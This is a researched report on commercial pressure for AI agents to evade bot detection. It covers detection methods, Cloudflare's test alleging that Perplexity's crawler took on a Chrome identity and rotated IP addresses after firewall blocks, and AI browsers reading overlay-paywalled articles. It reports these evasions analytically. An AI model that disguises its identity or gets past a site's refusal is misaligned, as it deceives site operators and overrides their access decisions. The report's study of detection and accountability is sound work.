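# Commercial pressure on AI developers to make their agents evade bot detection

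## How websites recognise automated visitors and refuse them

Bot detection is the set of methods websites use to tell automated visitors from people. For years its main targets were programs that posted spam, tried out stolen passwords or copied pages in bulk. Its targets now include AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out a user's task, such as comparing flights, filling a shopping basket or summarising a news article, by taking a series of actions like opening pages and filling in forms. Many websites block agents even when a willing customer has sent them. An agent that looks like an ordinary person's browser has a better chance of getting in, so the company that sells it has a commercial reason not to identify it. Since 2025 this has led to public accusations, lawsuits and a bill in the US Congress.

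Cloudflare, a company that filters visitors for websites, reported in *The Internet has a second audience* (30 September 2026) that more than half of the traffic to its customers' sites is automated and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it. In August, The Stack's *AI is taking over the internet* (2026) gave Cloudflare's figure as 60.5% of requests for web pages. The share depends on who counts and what they count. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the company's data rough when bots first overtook people in it, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is pay to crawl* (2026). *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study of how AI agents appear to websites, cites a different count that had bots at 51% of web traffic as early as 2024. Much automated traffic has nothing to do with AI. The same study puts AI bots at 8.7% of page traffic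 in 2025.

### Four kinds of AI traffic

Wang and colleagues sort AI bots by purpose. AI companies run crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages in bulk, for two separate purposes. Their other bots visit a page only to carry out a task a user has given them.

| Kind | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | Collects pages in bulk as material for training a model | OpenAI's GPTBot |
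| Search crawler | Collects pages in bulk to build the index behind an AI search product | OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot |
| User-triggered fetcher | Fetches a page because a user has just asked a question that needs it | OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, Perplexity's Perplexity-User |
| Browsing agent | Clicks, types and scrolls in a browser to carry out a user's task | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome |

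Site operators, who decide which visitors a website serves, have practical reasons to distinguish between kinds of automated visitor. A search crawler may bring readers later, while a training crawler brings none. A fetcher serves one person, who may never open the page, and a browsing agent may place an order. Prince has remarked that "bot", "crawler" and "agent" all mean the same thing, and that people choose the word according to whether they approve. However, *Say it once* (2026) describes a tool from his company, Cloudflare, that works from separate policies for search, agents and training.

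### Why site operators refuse them

The oldest reason for refusing automated visitors is server load. *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a paper for an internet standards workshop, recounts how crawlers overwhelmed Martijn Koster's website in 1994. Operators still complain about load because they pay for the bandwidth crawlers use, and heavy crawling can slow a site down for people.

The second reason is fraud, which led shops and banks to screen visitors long before language models existed. Criminals use automated browsers to try stolen passwords on thousands of accounts, and resellers use them to buy up scarce goods. A Cloudflare post on account abuse (2026) gives the example of one account used from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes. A legitimate agent can trigger the same fraud checks because it also works fast and may run on a machine far from its user.

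Websites also have a financial reason to refuse automated visitors. A news site funded by advertising earns nothing when software reads a page and passes a summary to the user. In the Cloudflare report *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear (2026) found that human traffic had fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of site. The figure does not establish that AI caused the whole fall, but readers who already have an answer have less reason to visit the site.

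Operators also object to unpaid use of what they publish. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. AI companies and publishers have signed more than 50 licensing agreements since 2023, and Weiss and colleagues argue that publishers' leverage to get these agreements comes from blocking. Cloudflare sells blocking tools, so it has an interest in this argument, but publishers with content to license still have a clear reason to refuse visitors who take it without paying.

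These reasons apply more to some visitors than to others. A browsing agent that orders one pair of shoes puts little load on the server and does not copy an archive. The shop may still refuse it because the agent will not look at advertisements and its orders may resemble those of a fraudulent program.

### What one request shows

When a user asks for a recipe and software requests the page from a cooking site, the request comes from a network address (an IP address), which the server needs in order to reply. The address usually shows what sort of network the visitor is on, such as a home broadband provider or a company's data centre. The request normally also includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request.

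If the server sends the page, scripts in it can collect traits of the visitor's browser, such as the screen resolution, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores. If the visitor interacts with the page, scripts can also record how it types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

When an agent fetches a recipe for someone, the website cannot identify that person unless the agent logs in to their account. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the difficulty as agents acting for millions of people while only the intermediary is visible to servers.

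### The user-agent string and its history

The user-agent string is the easiest of these signals to read and the easiest to falsify, because whoever writes the software also writes the string. It has never been strictly accurate. In the early 1990s the two popular browsers were Mosaic and Netscape Navigator. Netscape's string began with "Mozilla", the browser's internal code name. Netscape could display things that Mosaic could not, so web developers began to send the better version of a page only to visitors whose string started with that word. Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which appeared in 1995, could display the better pages too, but these sites would not have sent them, so Microsoft put "Mozilla" at the front of its own string. Leenheer (2024), in *A brief history of the User-Agent string*, observes that every browser has done the same since.

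WebAIM's *History of the browser user-agent string* traces how the copying continued. The Linux browser Konqueror added the words "like Gecko" to get pages that sites reserved for Gecko, the engine inside Firefox. Apple built Safari on Konqueror's engine and kept the words, and Google then made Chrome's string resemble Safari's. Mozilla's *User-Agent*, a reference page for web developers, gives an example of the string that Chrome sends from a Linux computer. It starts with "Mozilla/5.0" and the name of the operating system, followed by the names of Apple's engine and Konqueror's engine, the words "like Gecko", then "Chrome" and finally "Safari". Only "Chrome" and the operating system identify what is really running. Barth (2010), in *Re: User-Agent Guidelines*, a message to a web standards mailing list, reported that some Chrome developers were adamant about fixing the mess but that the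 need for compatibility prevented it. Including the word "Safari", Barth wrote, was "massively important to making the browser actually work in the real world."

A false word in a user-agent string is therefore weak evidence of deceit. Even declared bots follow the custom, and the string OpenAI publishes for GPTBot starts with "Mozilla/5.0" before giving the crawler's name and a link to a page about it. But this history is a poor excuse for an agent that omits its own name. Browser makers borrowed other names but generally kept their own too, so anyone who knew the conventions could still tell Chrome from Safari. If an agent sends Chrome's string unchanged, the website's operator can't use the string to tell the agent from Chrome.

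### Rules that nothing enforces

Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994 in response to the crawlers of the time. It is a file in which a site lists the pages that automated visitors may or may not fetch. For example, a site can use the line `User-agent: GPTBot` followed by `Disallow: /` to ask OpenAI's training crawler not to fetch any of its pages. A crawler is supposed to fetch the file first and follow the rules under its own name. If its name is missing, it follows the rules under an asterisk, which apply to all crawlers not named in the file. If there are no such rules, it may fetch any page.

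Nothing forces a crawler to follow robots.txt. *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), which standardised the format, describes the rules as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor" and states that they "are not a form of access authorization." It advises sites that need to control access to use a security measure such as a password. According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, only about 13% of 668,523 websites in a September 2026 sample had robots.txt rules specifically for AI crawlers.

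There is also a dispute over which clients robots.txt covers. Koster and colleagues wrote their standard for crawlers, which they define as automated clients, and they mention the browser as a client that displays a page. An AI browser, which is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read and act on pages, fits both descriptions. Developers have tended to resolve this kind of ambiguity in their own favour. Google states that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt because a user requested the page. OpenAI gives the same reason for warning that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. Until 9 December 2025, OpenAI had listed ChatGPT-User among the fetchers that robots.txt governed, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. The argument has some force, since nobody expects a person's browser to consult robots.txt,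 but it also means that operators cannot rely on a rule they have written against ChatGPT-User.

### Checking, blocking and testing

A website operator can check a bot's claimed name against its network address. OpenAI and Google publish the address ranges their bots use, so a visitor that calls itself GPTBot but comes from an address outside OpenAI's list is probably an impostor. *Cloudflare: Machine Traffic Could Hit 1,000x Human Traffic In 5 Years* (2026), an article in Search Engine Journal, reports that the busiest apparent AI crawler on its writer's own site, with about 1,500 visits in a day under the name of the nonprofit web archive Common Crawl, was a program hunting for login keys. Web Bot Auth, a newer scheme in which a bot signs its requests cryptographically, gives stronger proof of identity than a name alone. Both methods can confirm a bot that identifies itself, but they cannot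 expose one that does not, because an ordinary person's browser also has an unlisted address and no signature.

Websites block automated visitors with a web application firewall, a filter that inspects each request before the site answers it. The firewall can refuse a visitor or limit how many pages it can fetch per minute. Unlike robots.txt, it works whether or not the bot's developer agrees. OpenAI tells advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot reach to check robots.txt first, which its crawlers obey voluntarily, and then firewall services such as Cloudflare or Akamai.

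Cloudflare's default settings matter because more than a fifth of the web sits behind its network. Since 2025 it has blocked AI training crawlers on new domains unless the owner chooses otherwise. In July 2026 it announced a further default policy for new customers that separates search, agent use and training, FutureCIO (2026) reported. As a result, a site may block a developer's product even if the site's owner has never thought about AI agents.

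When a firewall can't determine whether a visitor is a person or a program, it can present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. Language models have made CAPTCHAs less effective, and Wang and colleagues note that agents can use a model's reasoning to solve them. Anthropic states that its bots will not attempt to bypass CAPTCHAs on the sites it crawls, though the wording refers only to crawling.

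The remaining method, fingerprinting, recognises visitors by their technical traits or behaviour and doesn't need their cooperation. A single trait, such as screen resolution, fits millions of people, but a few dozen together can single out one machine or one make of software. Inconsistencies also help, such as when a browser reports that it is running on a Mac but uses a Windows keyboard shortcut. Behavioural fingerprinting examines typing rhythm, mouse movement and scrolling. People pause, overlap their keystrokes and make mistakes, whereas software may fill a whole field at once. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, such behaviour identified agents more reliably than browser traits did. However, behavioural fingerprinting works only after the page has loaded and the visitor has begun to act, and it requires the site to record the behaviour of its human visitors as well.

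### Agents in the data centre and agents at home

How well these methods work depends on where the agent runs. A cloud agent, such as ChatGPT Agent or Meta's Manus, uses a browser on a remote machine. Its requests typically come from a data centre, and its browser has the traits of a rented server. A website operator can refuse whole blocks of data-centre addresses and lose few human visitors.

A local agent runs on the user's computer, either in an AI browser such as OpenAI's Atlas or Perplexity's Comet, or as an addition to the user's existing browser, such as Claude for Chrome. Its requests come from the user's home connection, and the screen, fonts and time zone are those of the user's laptop. Many of these products use Chromium, the open-source code beneath Chrome, and send the same generic user-agent string. Wang and colleagues conclude that websites cannot tell such an agent from a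 person by IP address and user-agent string. Blocking the address would shut out the customer along with the agent. Sometimes the two take turns within one visit, with the user choosing a product and the agent filling in the delivery form.

### Declared, undeclared and disguised agents

A *declared* agent identifies itself to the site in a form the site can act on. If a travel agent's software sends its product name in the user-agent string and connects from published IP addresses, a hotel site can admit or refuse it with a single rule. A notice on the developer's website would not count, because the hotel's server never receives it.

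An *undeclared* agent does not identify itself as automated, so it appears to be an ordinary browser. For example, an AI browser is undeclared if it sends Chromium's standard user-agent string while its agent books a room. The developer may have reused Chromium's code and left the string unchanged without intending to hide the agent.

A *disguised* agent is an undeclared agent whose appearance somebody chose or changed to get past a block. Suppose the hotel site blocks the travel agent's software by name. If the same software then returns without the name, and the hotel's server records the visit as coming from Chrome, the software is a disguised agent.

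An AI browser and an agent deliberately altered to evade detection may look the same in a server's records. They differ in the developer's purpose, which has to be shown by other evidence, such as a change made soon after a site blocked the software, an internal document or an advertisement. Developers of AI browsers can also argue that they don't need to declare these visits as automated, because a person owns the browser and gave the order. A site operator can answer that its rules apply to whoever or whatever is carrying out the actions on the site.

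## Perplexity's undeclared crawlers and Cloudflare's test

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, of disguising its software to read websites that had blocked it. Perplexity denied the charge the same day. The two companies disagreed about whose requests Cloudflare had seen and whether a website may block software acting on a user's request.

### What a blocked page costs

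Perplexity's product is an answer engine, which reads web pages and writes a direct answer instead of listing links. Many questions need up-to-date pages. Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025), the company's reply to Cloudflare, gives the example of someone asking for the latest reviews of a new restaurant. The software has no stored copy of those reviews, so it visits the relevant sites after the person asks.

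The Cloudflare report that started the dispute, *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues), describes what happened when a site successfully blocked Perplexity's crawlers. Perplexity answered from other sources, including other websites, and the answer was less specific and lacked details from the original page. A user who gets a vague answer can ask a competitor instead, so a developer that accepts the block risks losing customers to one that does not.

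HotHardware's *Cloudflare Exposes Perplexity's Deceptive Web Crawling Tactics* put Perplexity's annual recurring revenue at $150 million and argued that the company could afford to get its content legitimately. But each licence covers one publisher, and a user's question can lead to any site on the web. Some publishers also dislike the product itself because it reduces visits to their sites. *Debating The Open Internet* (Harrison, 2025), a report for the investment firm Contrary, quotes one of them.

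### The complaints of 2024

Perplexity had faced similar accusations for more than a year. In June 2024 the developer Robb Knight disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and found that it could still summarise an article on the site. *Perplexity AI Is Lying about Their User Agent*, a blog post, quotes Knight's conclusion from the server logs that the visits came from headless browsers, which run without a visible window. The browsers did not send Perplexity's name or use its published IP addresses. The post speculates that Perplexity probably left its name off on-demand requests so that sites would not block them.

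The magazine WIRED then confirmed Knight's finding, according to Gizmodo's *Perplexity Is Reportedly Letting Its AI Break a Basic Rule*. WIRED had blocked Perplexity's crawler earlier that year, but the service kept summarising the magazine's articles in detail. Both investigations traced the visits to an unlisted IP address. Amazon, which rented servers to Perplexity, told Fortune (2024) that it was assessing WIRED's information.

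### How Cloudflare ran its test

Cloudflare's investigation began with customers who had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and written firewall rules against both of its declared programs: PerplexityBot, which builds its search index, and Perplexity-User, which fetches pages to answer users' questions. The customers could see the firewall blocking both programs, but Perplexity still had their content. Cloudflare confirmed that the blocks worked on the pages in question, then set up its own experiment.

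Corral and colleagues bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could have discovered through public links. Each domain's robots.txt file disallowed all automated access, and firewall rules blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When they then asked Perplexity about the domains, it gave detailed answers about their content.

Perplexity's answers had to come from the test sites themselves, because the domains were new and nobody outside Cloudflare knew about their pages. If Cloudflare had used an established news site, Perplexity might have taken the substance of an article from another site that quoted it, from an old search index or from a model's training data.

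On the test sites, Perplexity's software first used its declared name. After the firewall refused it, requests arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome 124 on a Mac, which didn't mention Perplexity. They came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list, some belonging to different network operators, and the addresses changed as Cloudflare blocked them. In some cases the crawler never requested robots.txt.

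The order of events is the most damaging part of this evidence. By Cloudflare's account, Perplexity's software already had its own declared name and presented a browser's user-agent string when sites blocked that name. If that is right, the agent was disguised, not merely undeclared.

Cloudflare also looked for the same undeclared crawler across its network. It counted 20 to 25 million requests a day under Perplexity's declared name and 3 to 6 million from the undeclared crawler, which visited tens of thousands of domains. On those figures, Perplexity hid the origin of between a tenth and a quarter of its requests. Cloudflare attributed the undeclared requests to Perplexity using a fingerprint that combined machine learning with network signals, but did not publish the details.

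### The comparison with ChatGPT

Corral and colleagues ran the same test on ChatGPT. Its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, requested robots.txt and stopped when it found that the site disallowed it. The researchers then removed that rule and had the firewall show ChatGPT a block page. It stopped again, and no further requests followed under any other user agent.

The comparison shows that a large competitor could run a similar service without changing its identity after a refusal. But because ChatGPT did what the site operator wanted, it had nothing from the page to use in an answer, while Perplexity described the page in detail. A customer comparing the two on that question would have preferred Perplexity.

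### Removal from the list of verified bots

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. The current rules for that list, Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, require a bot to identify itself honestly, obey robots.txt, keep to reasonable request rates and not evade site operators' preferences. In the past, Cloudflare's default settings exempted verified bots from blocking, so a company on the list could reach many sites whose owners had never decided whether to allow it. Perplexity lost that exemption even for requests that identified themselves as Perplexity's.

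Cloudflare also added the undeclared crawler's fingerprint to its rule for blocking AI crawlers, which free customers can use too. It reported that its paid bot-management system had already scored all of this traffic as automated, and that none of the traffic had passed the system's challenges. The disguise therefore worked mainly against sites that had blocked Perplexity by name and relied on its crawlers to identify themselves.

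### The argument from the human assistant

Perplexity's main argument was that Cloudflare had mistaken an assistant for a crawler. The company said that its fetcher acts only on a user's question, uses the content for that answer, and neither stores it nor trains on it. A human assistant sent to look something up would open the page in a browser without reading robots.txt or telling the site who they worked for. On this view, the right to read a public page belongs to the user, who may use any tool to do so.

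Perplexity also argued that if a company such as Cloudflare has the power to decide which tools are legitimate, people's access to the web depends on whether it has approved the tools they use. Perplexity called the result "a two-tiered internet" and warned that it would favour established giants over newer services. Someone researching an illness through an assistant that Cloudflare had misclassified would be unable to read information available to someone with an ordinary browser.

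Several facts support the distinction between fetching and crawling. Google has a similar policy for its own fetchers. Akamai, which competes with Cloudflare in selling bot protection, also categorizes Perplexity-User separately from crawlers. In Cloudflare's own traffic data for July 2025, requests from Perplexity-User rose and fell in a daily cycle, as expected if people's questions triggered them. Cloudflare's test also fits Perplexity's description, because Cloudflare got its result by asking questions and so detected software fetching pages on request. The word "crawlers" in the title of its report is therefore open to dispute.

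This partly answers the complaint about robots.txt, but not the one about the firewall. Cloudflare's customers had written a rule against Perplexity-User, the program that fetches pages at users' request, and the firewall had enforced it. A human assistant who is turned away from a private library cannot justify returning under a false name by saying that the employer is waiting for the book. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog *Daring Fireball*, pointed out on 5 August that Perplexity had not tried to explain in its reply why a generic browser identity appeared once a site had disallowed the declared one.

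Some users whom Harrison quotes argued that software fetching a page for a person should look like a browser, because it is doing a browser's job. Perplexity did not use this bolder defence, which would have been awkward for a company that publishes the name Perplexity-User so that site operators can recognise its visits.

The comparison with a human assistant is also weak because an AI assistant might keep what it fetches. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI search services treat web pages, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used a page fetched for one user to answer another user's question. Perplexity stated that it uses a page only for the question at hand, and the study's findings do not contradict this. But a site operator who sees a single request cannot check Perplexity's claim.

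### Whose requests they were

Perplexity also argued that the undeclared traffic belonged to somebody else. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, dismissed Cloudflare's post as a sales pitch and told TechCrunch that the bot it named "isn't even ours", according to Tom's Guide's *Perplexity accused of scraping websites even when told not to*. In its published reply, Perplexity attributed the 3 to 6 million daily requests to Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said that it used Browserbase only for specialised tasks and made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through it.

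Harrison treats these two statements as a change of story. They are compatible if Dwyer meant that another company ran the browsers, though the first statement did not mention that Perplexity was that company's customer.

The Browserbase explanation is a reasonable objection to Cloudflare's count. One company's rented browsers may have much the same fingerprint whoever rents them, so Cloudflare could have recognised Browserbase correctly and then attributed all of its customers' traffic to Perplexity. Outsourcing is also common in the industry, and Akamai reports that not every AI vendor does all its own scraping. If Perplexity's number is right, Cloudflare overstated the undeclared traffic at least 67-fold.

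The explanation is a much weaker answer to the test. Cloudflare asked Perplexity about pages that nobody else knew existed, requests for those pages arrived, and Perplexity described what was on them. Another Browserbase customer would have had no reason to visit. The requests may well have come from Browserbase's machines, among the 45,000 a day that Perplexity acknowledges, in which case the website would have seen an address other than Perplexity's. But they would still have been made for Perplexity and used in its answers.

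Dwyer also argued that the screenshots in Cloudflare's post "show that no content was accessed", which contradicts Cloudflare's claim that the answers described the exact content of its test sites. If Dwyer was right, the experiment failed. The written reply criticizes Cloudflare's traffic count, its diagram of Perplexity's workflow and its refusal to answer questions about its methods, but does not address this point or mention the test domains.

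In *Billions of agents, one internet*, an undated statement that names both Perplexity and Cloudflare, Browserbase argues that agents will need to identify themselves if the web is to stay open, and that they will do so only if websites stop punishing them for it. The statement does not settle who sent the requests, but it describes the incentive fairly, because the firewall blocked Perplexity-User by its declared name.

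### Cloudflare's interest in the result

Cloudflare sells protection against the kind of crawling it reported, and its post about Perplexity recommends the company's own bot management to site operators. The post appeared about a month after Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid for content, and a well-known offender was useful publicity for that campaign. Since then, Cloudflare has promoted tools for charging AI agents as well as blocking them, and its *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes a future web that is "payable". A critic whom Harrison quotes accused the company of trying to become "the toll collector on the information superhighway."

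Cloudflare's conflict of interest casts more doubt on its daily counts than on its test. Nobody outside the company can check the counts, because it published neither its logs nor the fingerprint, and larger numbers made its post more striking. The test's design is public and simple, so anyone with a new domain and a firewall could repeat it. A negative result today would not clear Perplexity, however, because the company could have changed its software since then. Corral and colleagues predicted that the behaviour would "almost certainly change" once their post was live.

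### Independent evidence

The closest thing to an independent check on Cloudflare's claims is the work of Knight and WIRED, who had no blocking service to sell. A year earlier, they reported similar requests, which came from unlisted IP addresses and did not name Perplexity. Their findings do not confirm Cloudflare's request count or its claim that Perplexity switched crawlers after a firewall block.

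Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six AI agents to websites they had set up with various defences. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could still tell all six from human visitors, and from one another, by combining traits of the network connection, the request and the browser. Measures meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot. It is therefore plausible that Cloudflare's fingerprint could pick out one disguised visitor among millions. However, the study distinguished between products, while Perplexity's objection concerns different customers of the same product.

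Outside research also supports the comparison with ChatGPT, at least as of the time of the study. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), which examined how websites can protect themselves from AI crawlers, found that ChatGPT's assistant requested robots.txt and fetched nothing else if the file disallowed the assistant.

### Changes since 2025

Perplexity's stated policy has not changed. In August 2026, *Perplexity robots.txt クロール検証手順* (AIUU, 2026), a Japanese guide for site operators, reported that Perplexity's documentation still warns that Perplexity-User might not follow robots.txt, on the grounds that it is an agent and not a bot. The documentation does not show whether undeclared requests continue.

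Perplexity's standing with Cloudflare also appears unchanged. In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a plan to grade verified bots on whether they obey robots.txt and slow down when a site asks them to. Rijo's *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (2026) reports that Cloudflare cited its removal of Perplexity as the precedent. Some of Cloudflare's help pages still mention Perplexity's programs. *Bot reference*, for instance, lists both, but only as major crawlers that customers may want to write rules about.

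OpenAI, which Cloudflare held up as the good example, has changed more. In August 2026, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reported new data showing ChatGPT's fetcher visiting sites that had disallowed it. That autumn, Chen and colleagues asked several AI services about pages on servers the researchers ran. Each page address included a tag for the service being asked, so the researchers could tell which service a request came from even if it used a false name.

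| Service | Name the website sees | Requests robots.txt | Requests per question when the page was forbidden or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | No | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes | 1 |
| xAI | An ordinary browser on a Mac | No | 4 to 14 |

Half of Cloudflare's praise for OpenAI is therefore out of date, since ChatGPT-User no longer checks robots.txt. The other half is still accurate, because OpenAI's fetcher made one request under its own name and did not try again when the server refused the page. A site operator can therefore still block it with a firewall rule. Cloudflare's rules for verified bots require them to obey robots.txt, so strict enforcement would count against both ChatGPT-User and Perplexity-User. The day before it published its grading plan, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it was working with OpenAI to help AI systems find useful content with fewer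 wasted requests.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, now shows websites much of what Cloudflare described in 2025. Its fetcher sends a browser's string and typically makes six requests for one question, from addresses spread over more than a thousand networks. In a sample of 100 requests, only 38 came from hosting companies. The servers in this study let every visitor in, so the results do not show xAI changing its appearance to get past a block. Cloudflare could accuse Perplexity of a switch only because Perplexity had first given its name. A fetcher that never gives one leaves no such trace in a website's logs.

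## AI browsers that read paywalled articles

An AI browser can get past a block on its developer's crawlers without changing its identity, because it already looks like an ordinary browser. In October 2025, Aisvarya Chandrasekar and Klaudia Jaźwińska of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how this affects publications that charge readers. They described the results in Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025), a week after OpenAI released its browser, Atlas.

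### The Tow Center's test

The researchers asked OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet to retrieve the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in MIT Technology Review, and both browsers did. Given the same prompt, ChatGPT and Perplexity's standard chat service answered that they could not open the article because the magazine had blocked the companies' crawlers.

The full-text result rests on a single article. It is also uncertain what kind of block the magazine used, because a chatbot's explanation of its own failure may be wrong. MediaPost reported that the technology site Gadgets 360 tried the same thing after the article appeared and was denied access. The developers or the magazine may have changed something, or the agents may have handled the request differently. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on the 2026 versions of these browsers. The nearest equivalent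 is a tool announced in April by TollBit (2026), a company that helps publishers charge bots. It lets a publisher see whether scraping services can extract an article from behind its paywall, but it does not test AI browsers.

### Why the browsers could read the article

The magazine's server had to send the page, and the page had to contain the text. These are separate matters.

The server sent the page because the visitor looked like a person using Chrome, so blocking the companies' named bots would not have stopped it. Columbia Journalism Review's description of Atlas's agent as indistinguishable from such a person is too strong as a general claim, because an agent's typing and scrolling can reveal it, though only after the server has sent the page.

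The page contained the text because MIT Technology Review used a client-side overlay paywall. With this kind of paywall, the server sends the whole article to the browser, where a prompt to subscribe or log in covers it. An agent can still read the text underneath. National Geographic and the Philadelphia Inquirer also use overlays. Publishers may accept this weakness partly because it lets search engines index their articles.

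The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg use server-side paywalls, which hold back the full text until the server verifies a subscriber's login. An agent without a login gets no more of the article than any other non-subscriber.

| Visitor | Overlay paywall | Server-side paywall |
|---|---|---|
| Declared agent that the site blocks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Declared agent that the site admits, no login | Full article | Free portion only |
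| Undeclared agent, no login | Full article | Free portion only |
| Undeclared agent in a subscriber's logged-in browser | Full article | Full article |

Only the agent's resemblance to Chrome is a problem of identification. Even if Atlas had identified itself and the magazine had let it in, Atlas could still have read the text under the overlay. A publisher can prevent this with a server-side paywall, without having to recognise agents. But a paywall protects only the articles the publisher charges for. A newspaper that offers free articles and wants to keep AI companies out still has to know which visitors are agents.

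On the test's evidence, both browsers were undeclared agents, but it does not show that either was disguised. Neither switched identity after being refused, whereas Cloudflare said Perplexity's crawler had. They may resemble Chrome simply because they are built on Chromium code. OpenAI already signed its cloud agent's requests, however, so it knew how to declare an agent.

### What a subscriber may ask an agent to do

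Once a subscriber has logged in, an AI browser can read the article and work with it on the subscriber's behalf, whichever paywall the publisher uses. The case for letting agents in is strongest here, because the subscriber has already paid and may want a summary, a translation or the answer to one question from a very long article. Blind subscribers, similarly, aren't expected to ask a newspaper's permission before using a screen reader.

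Publishers have more reason to object to how the text is used after the browser reads it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, OpenAI says it does not train its models on what users read in Atlas unless they opt in to "browser memories", and that it will not train on pages that have blocked its crawler. ChatGPT can still retain key details from those pages. The researchers concluded that it was unclear how much OpenAI was learning from articles that its users unlocked.

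A publisher's terms may treat personal use differently from AI development. Press Gazette, a trade publication that tracks deals and lawsuits between publishers and AI companies, gives the example of US News & World Report, which permits reproduction for "non-commercial, personal use" but prohibits using its content to develop software or AI models. A summary that a subscriber reads once fits the permission fairly well. It is less clear whether the terms allow a developer's product to store details of the article for later conversations.

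The subscriber's claim also does little to justify the browsers' behavior in the Tow Center's main result, where they got past an overlay meant to make readers pay.

### How Atlas treated publishers that were suing OpenAI

The researchers found that Atlas seemed to avoid reading pages from media companies that were suing OpenAI. They did not see the same behaviour in Comet.

When asked to summarise an article from PCMag, whose owner Ziff Davis had sued OpenAI in April 2025, OpenAI's Atlas pieced together a substitute from tweets about the article, syndicated versions, citations in other outlets and related coverage. Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, had documented agents reconstructing articles from such "digital breadcrumbs" in July 2025. For an article in The New York Times, which is also suing OpenAI, Atlas instead summarised reporting on the same topic from The Guardian, The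 Washington Post, Reuters and the Associated Press. All of these except Reuters had licensing agreements with OpenAI, according to Press Gazette's list of deals.

If OpenAI built this restraint in on purpose, it can respect a refusal whenever it chooses. The publishers' servers did not need to detect Atlas, because an agent's own software can identify the site it is about to open. OpenAI could use the same method for any site that has refused its other bots. MIT Technology Review had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, but Atlas still opened its article. The researchers did not establish why Atlas avoided some publishers and not others, but legal risk is the most likely reason, since the publishers it avoided were the ones that had gone to court. The case that includes the Times's suit against OpenAI was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs,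 US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

Even for these publishers, the refusal only partly worked. A summary of other outlets' reporting doesn't copy the Times's text, and nobody owns the facts of a news story. But a reader who asked for a Times article got that summary instead, so the Times still lost the visit.

### Licence fees, subscriptions and advertising

Licence fees give some idea of what access to journalism is worth to AI developers. Press Gazette cites reports from 2024 that OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year to train on their content. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Meta later agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year. Even at the bottom of OpenAI's range, licences with 500 publishers would cost $500 million a year.

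An AI browser does not save its developer that whole sum, because the 2024 offers were for training, and OpenAI says it keeps blocked pages out of training even when a user reads them in Atlas. The developer does avoid paying for the live pages its agent reads for users. It also avoids the commercial cost of offering a product that cannot open articles its users ask for.

In 2025 Perplexity set up a $42.5 million pool to pay publishers for this kind of reading, under a subscription called Comet Plus, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Payments depend partly on how often Comet's agent uses a publisher's content to complete a task. In doing so, Perplexity accepts that its agent's visits have value to it, but it pays only the outlets that take part. Publishers have been wary of the scheme. Digiday's *Perplexity's new 'trust and transparency' pitch does little to win over publishers* quotes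 one who was sceptical because of the company's "past behavior and open lawsuits", and notes that Perplexity has relied on sharing revenue, while competitors pay for licences or for each crawl.

A reader who can get a subscriber-only article through an AI browser has less reason to subscribe. Nobody seems to have measured how many subscriptions publishers have lost this way, and the number may be small while few people use AI browsers.

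An AI browser may load a page's advertisements along with its text. If the user sees only the agent's summary, the advertiser may pay for an advertisement that nobody looked at. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) warns that automated visits distort the audience figures that advertising prices depend on.

In response, Cloudflare began blocking training crawlers and agents by default on 15 September 2026. The default applies to new domains, on pages that carry advertisements, because Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Its category of agents includes ChatGPT-User and models driving a Chrome browser. Because the rule can affect only agents that Cloudflare recognises, a developer that declares its agent will now lose access on many new sites where an undeclared competitor might keep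 it.

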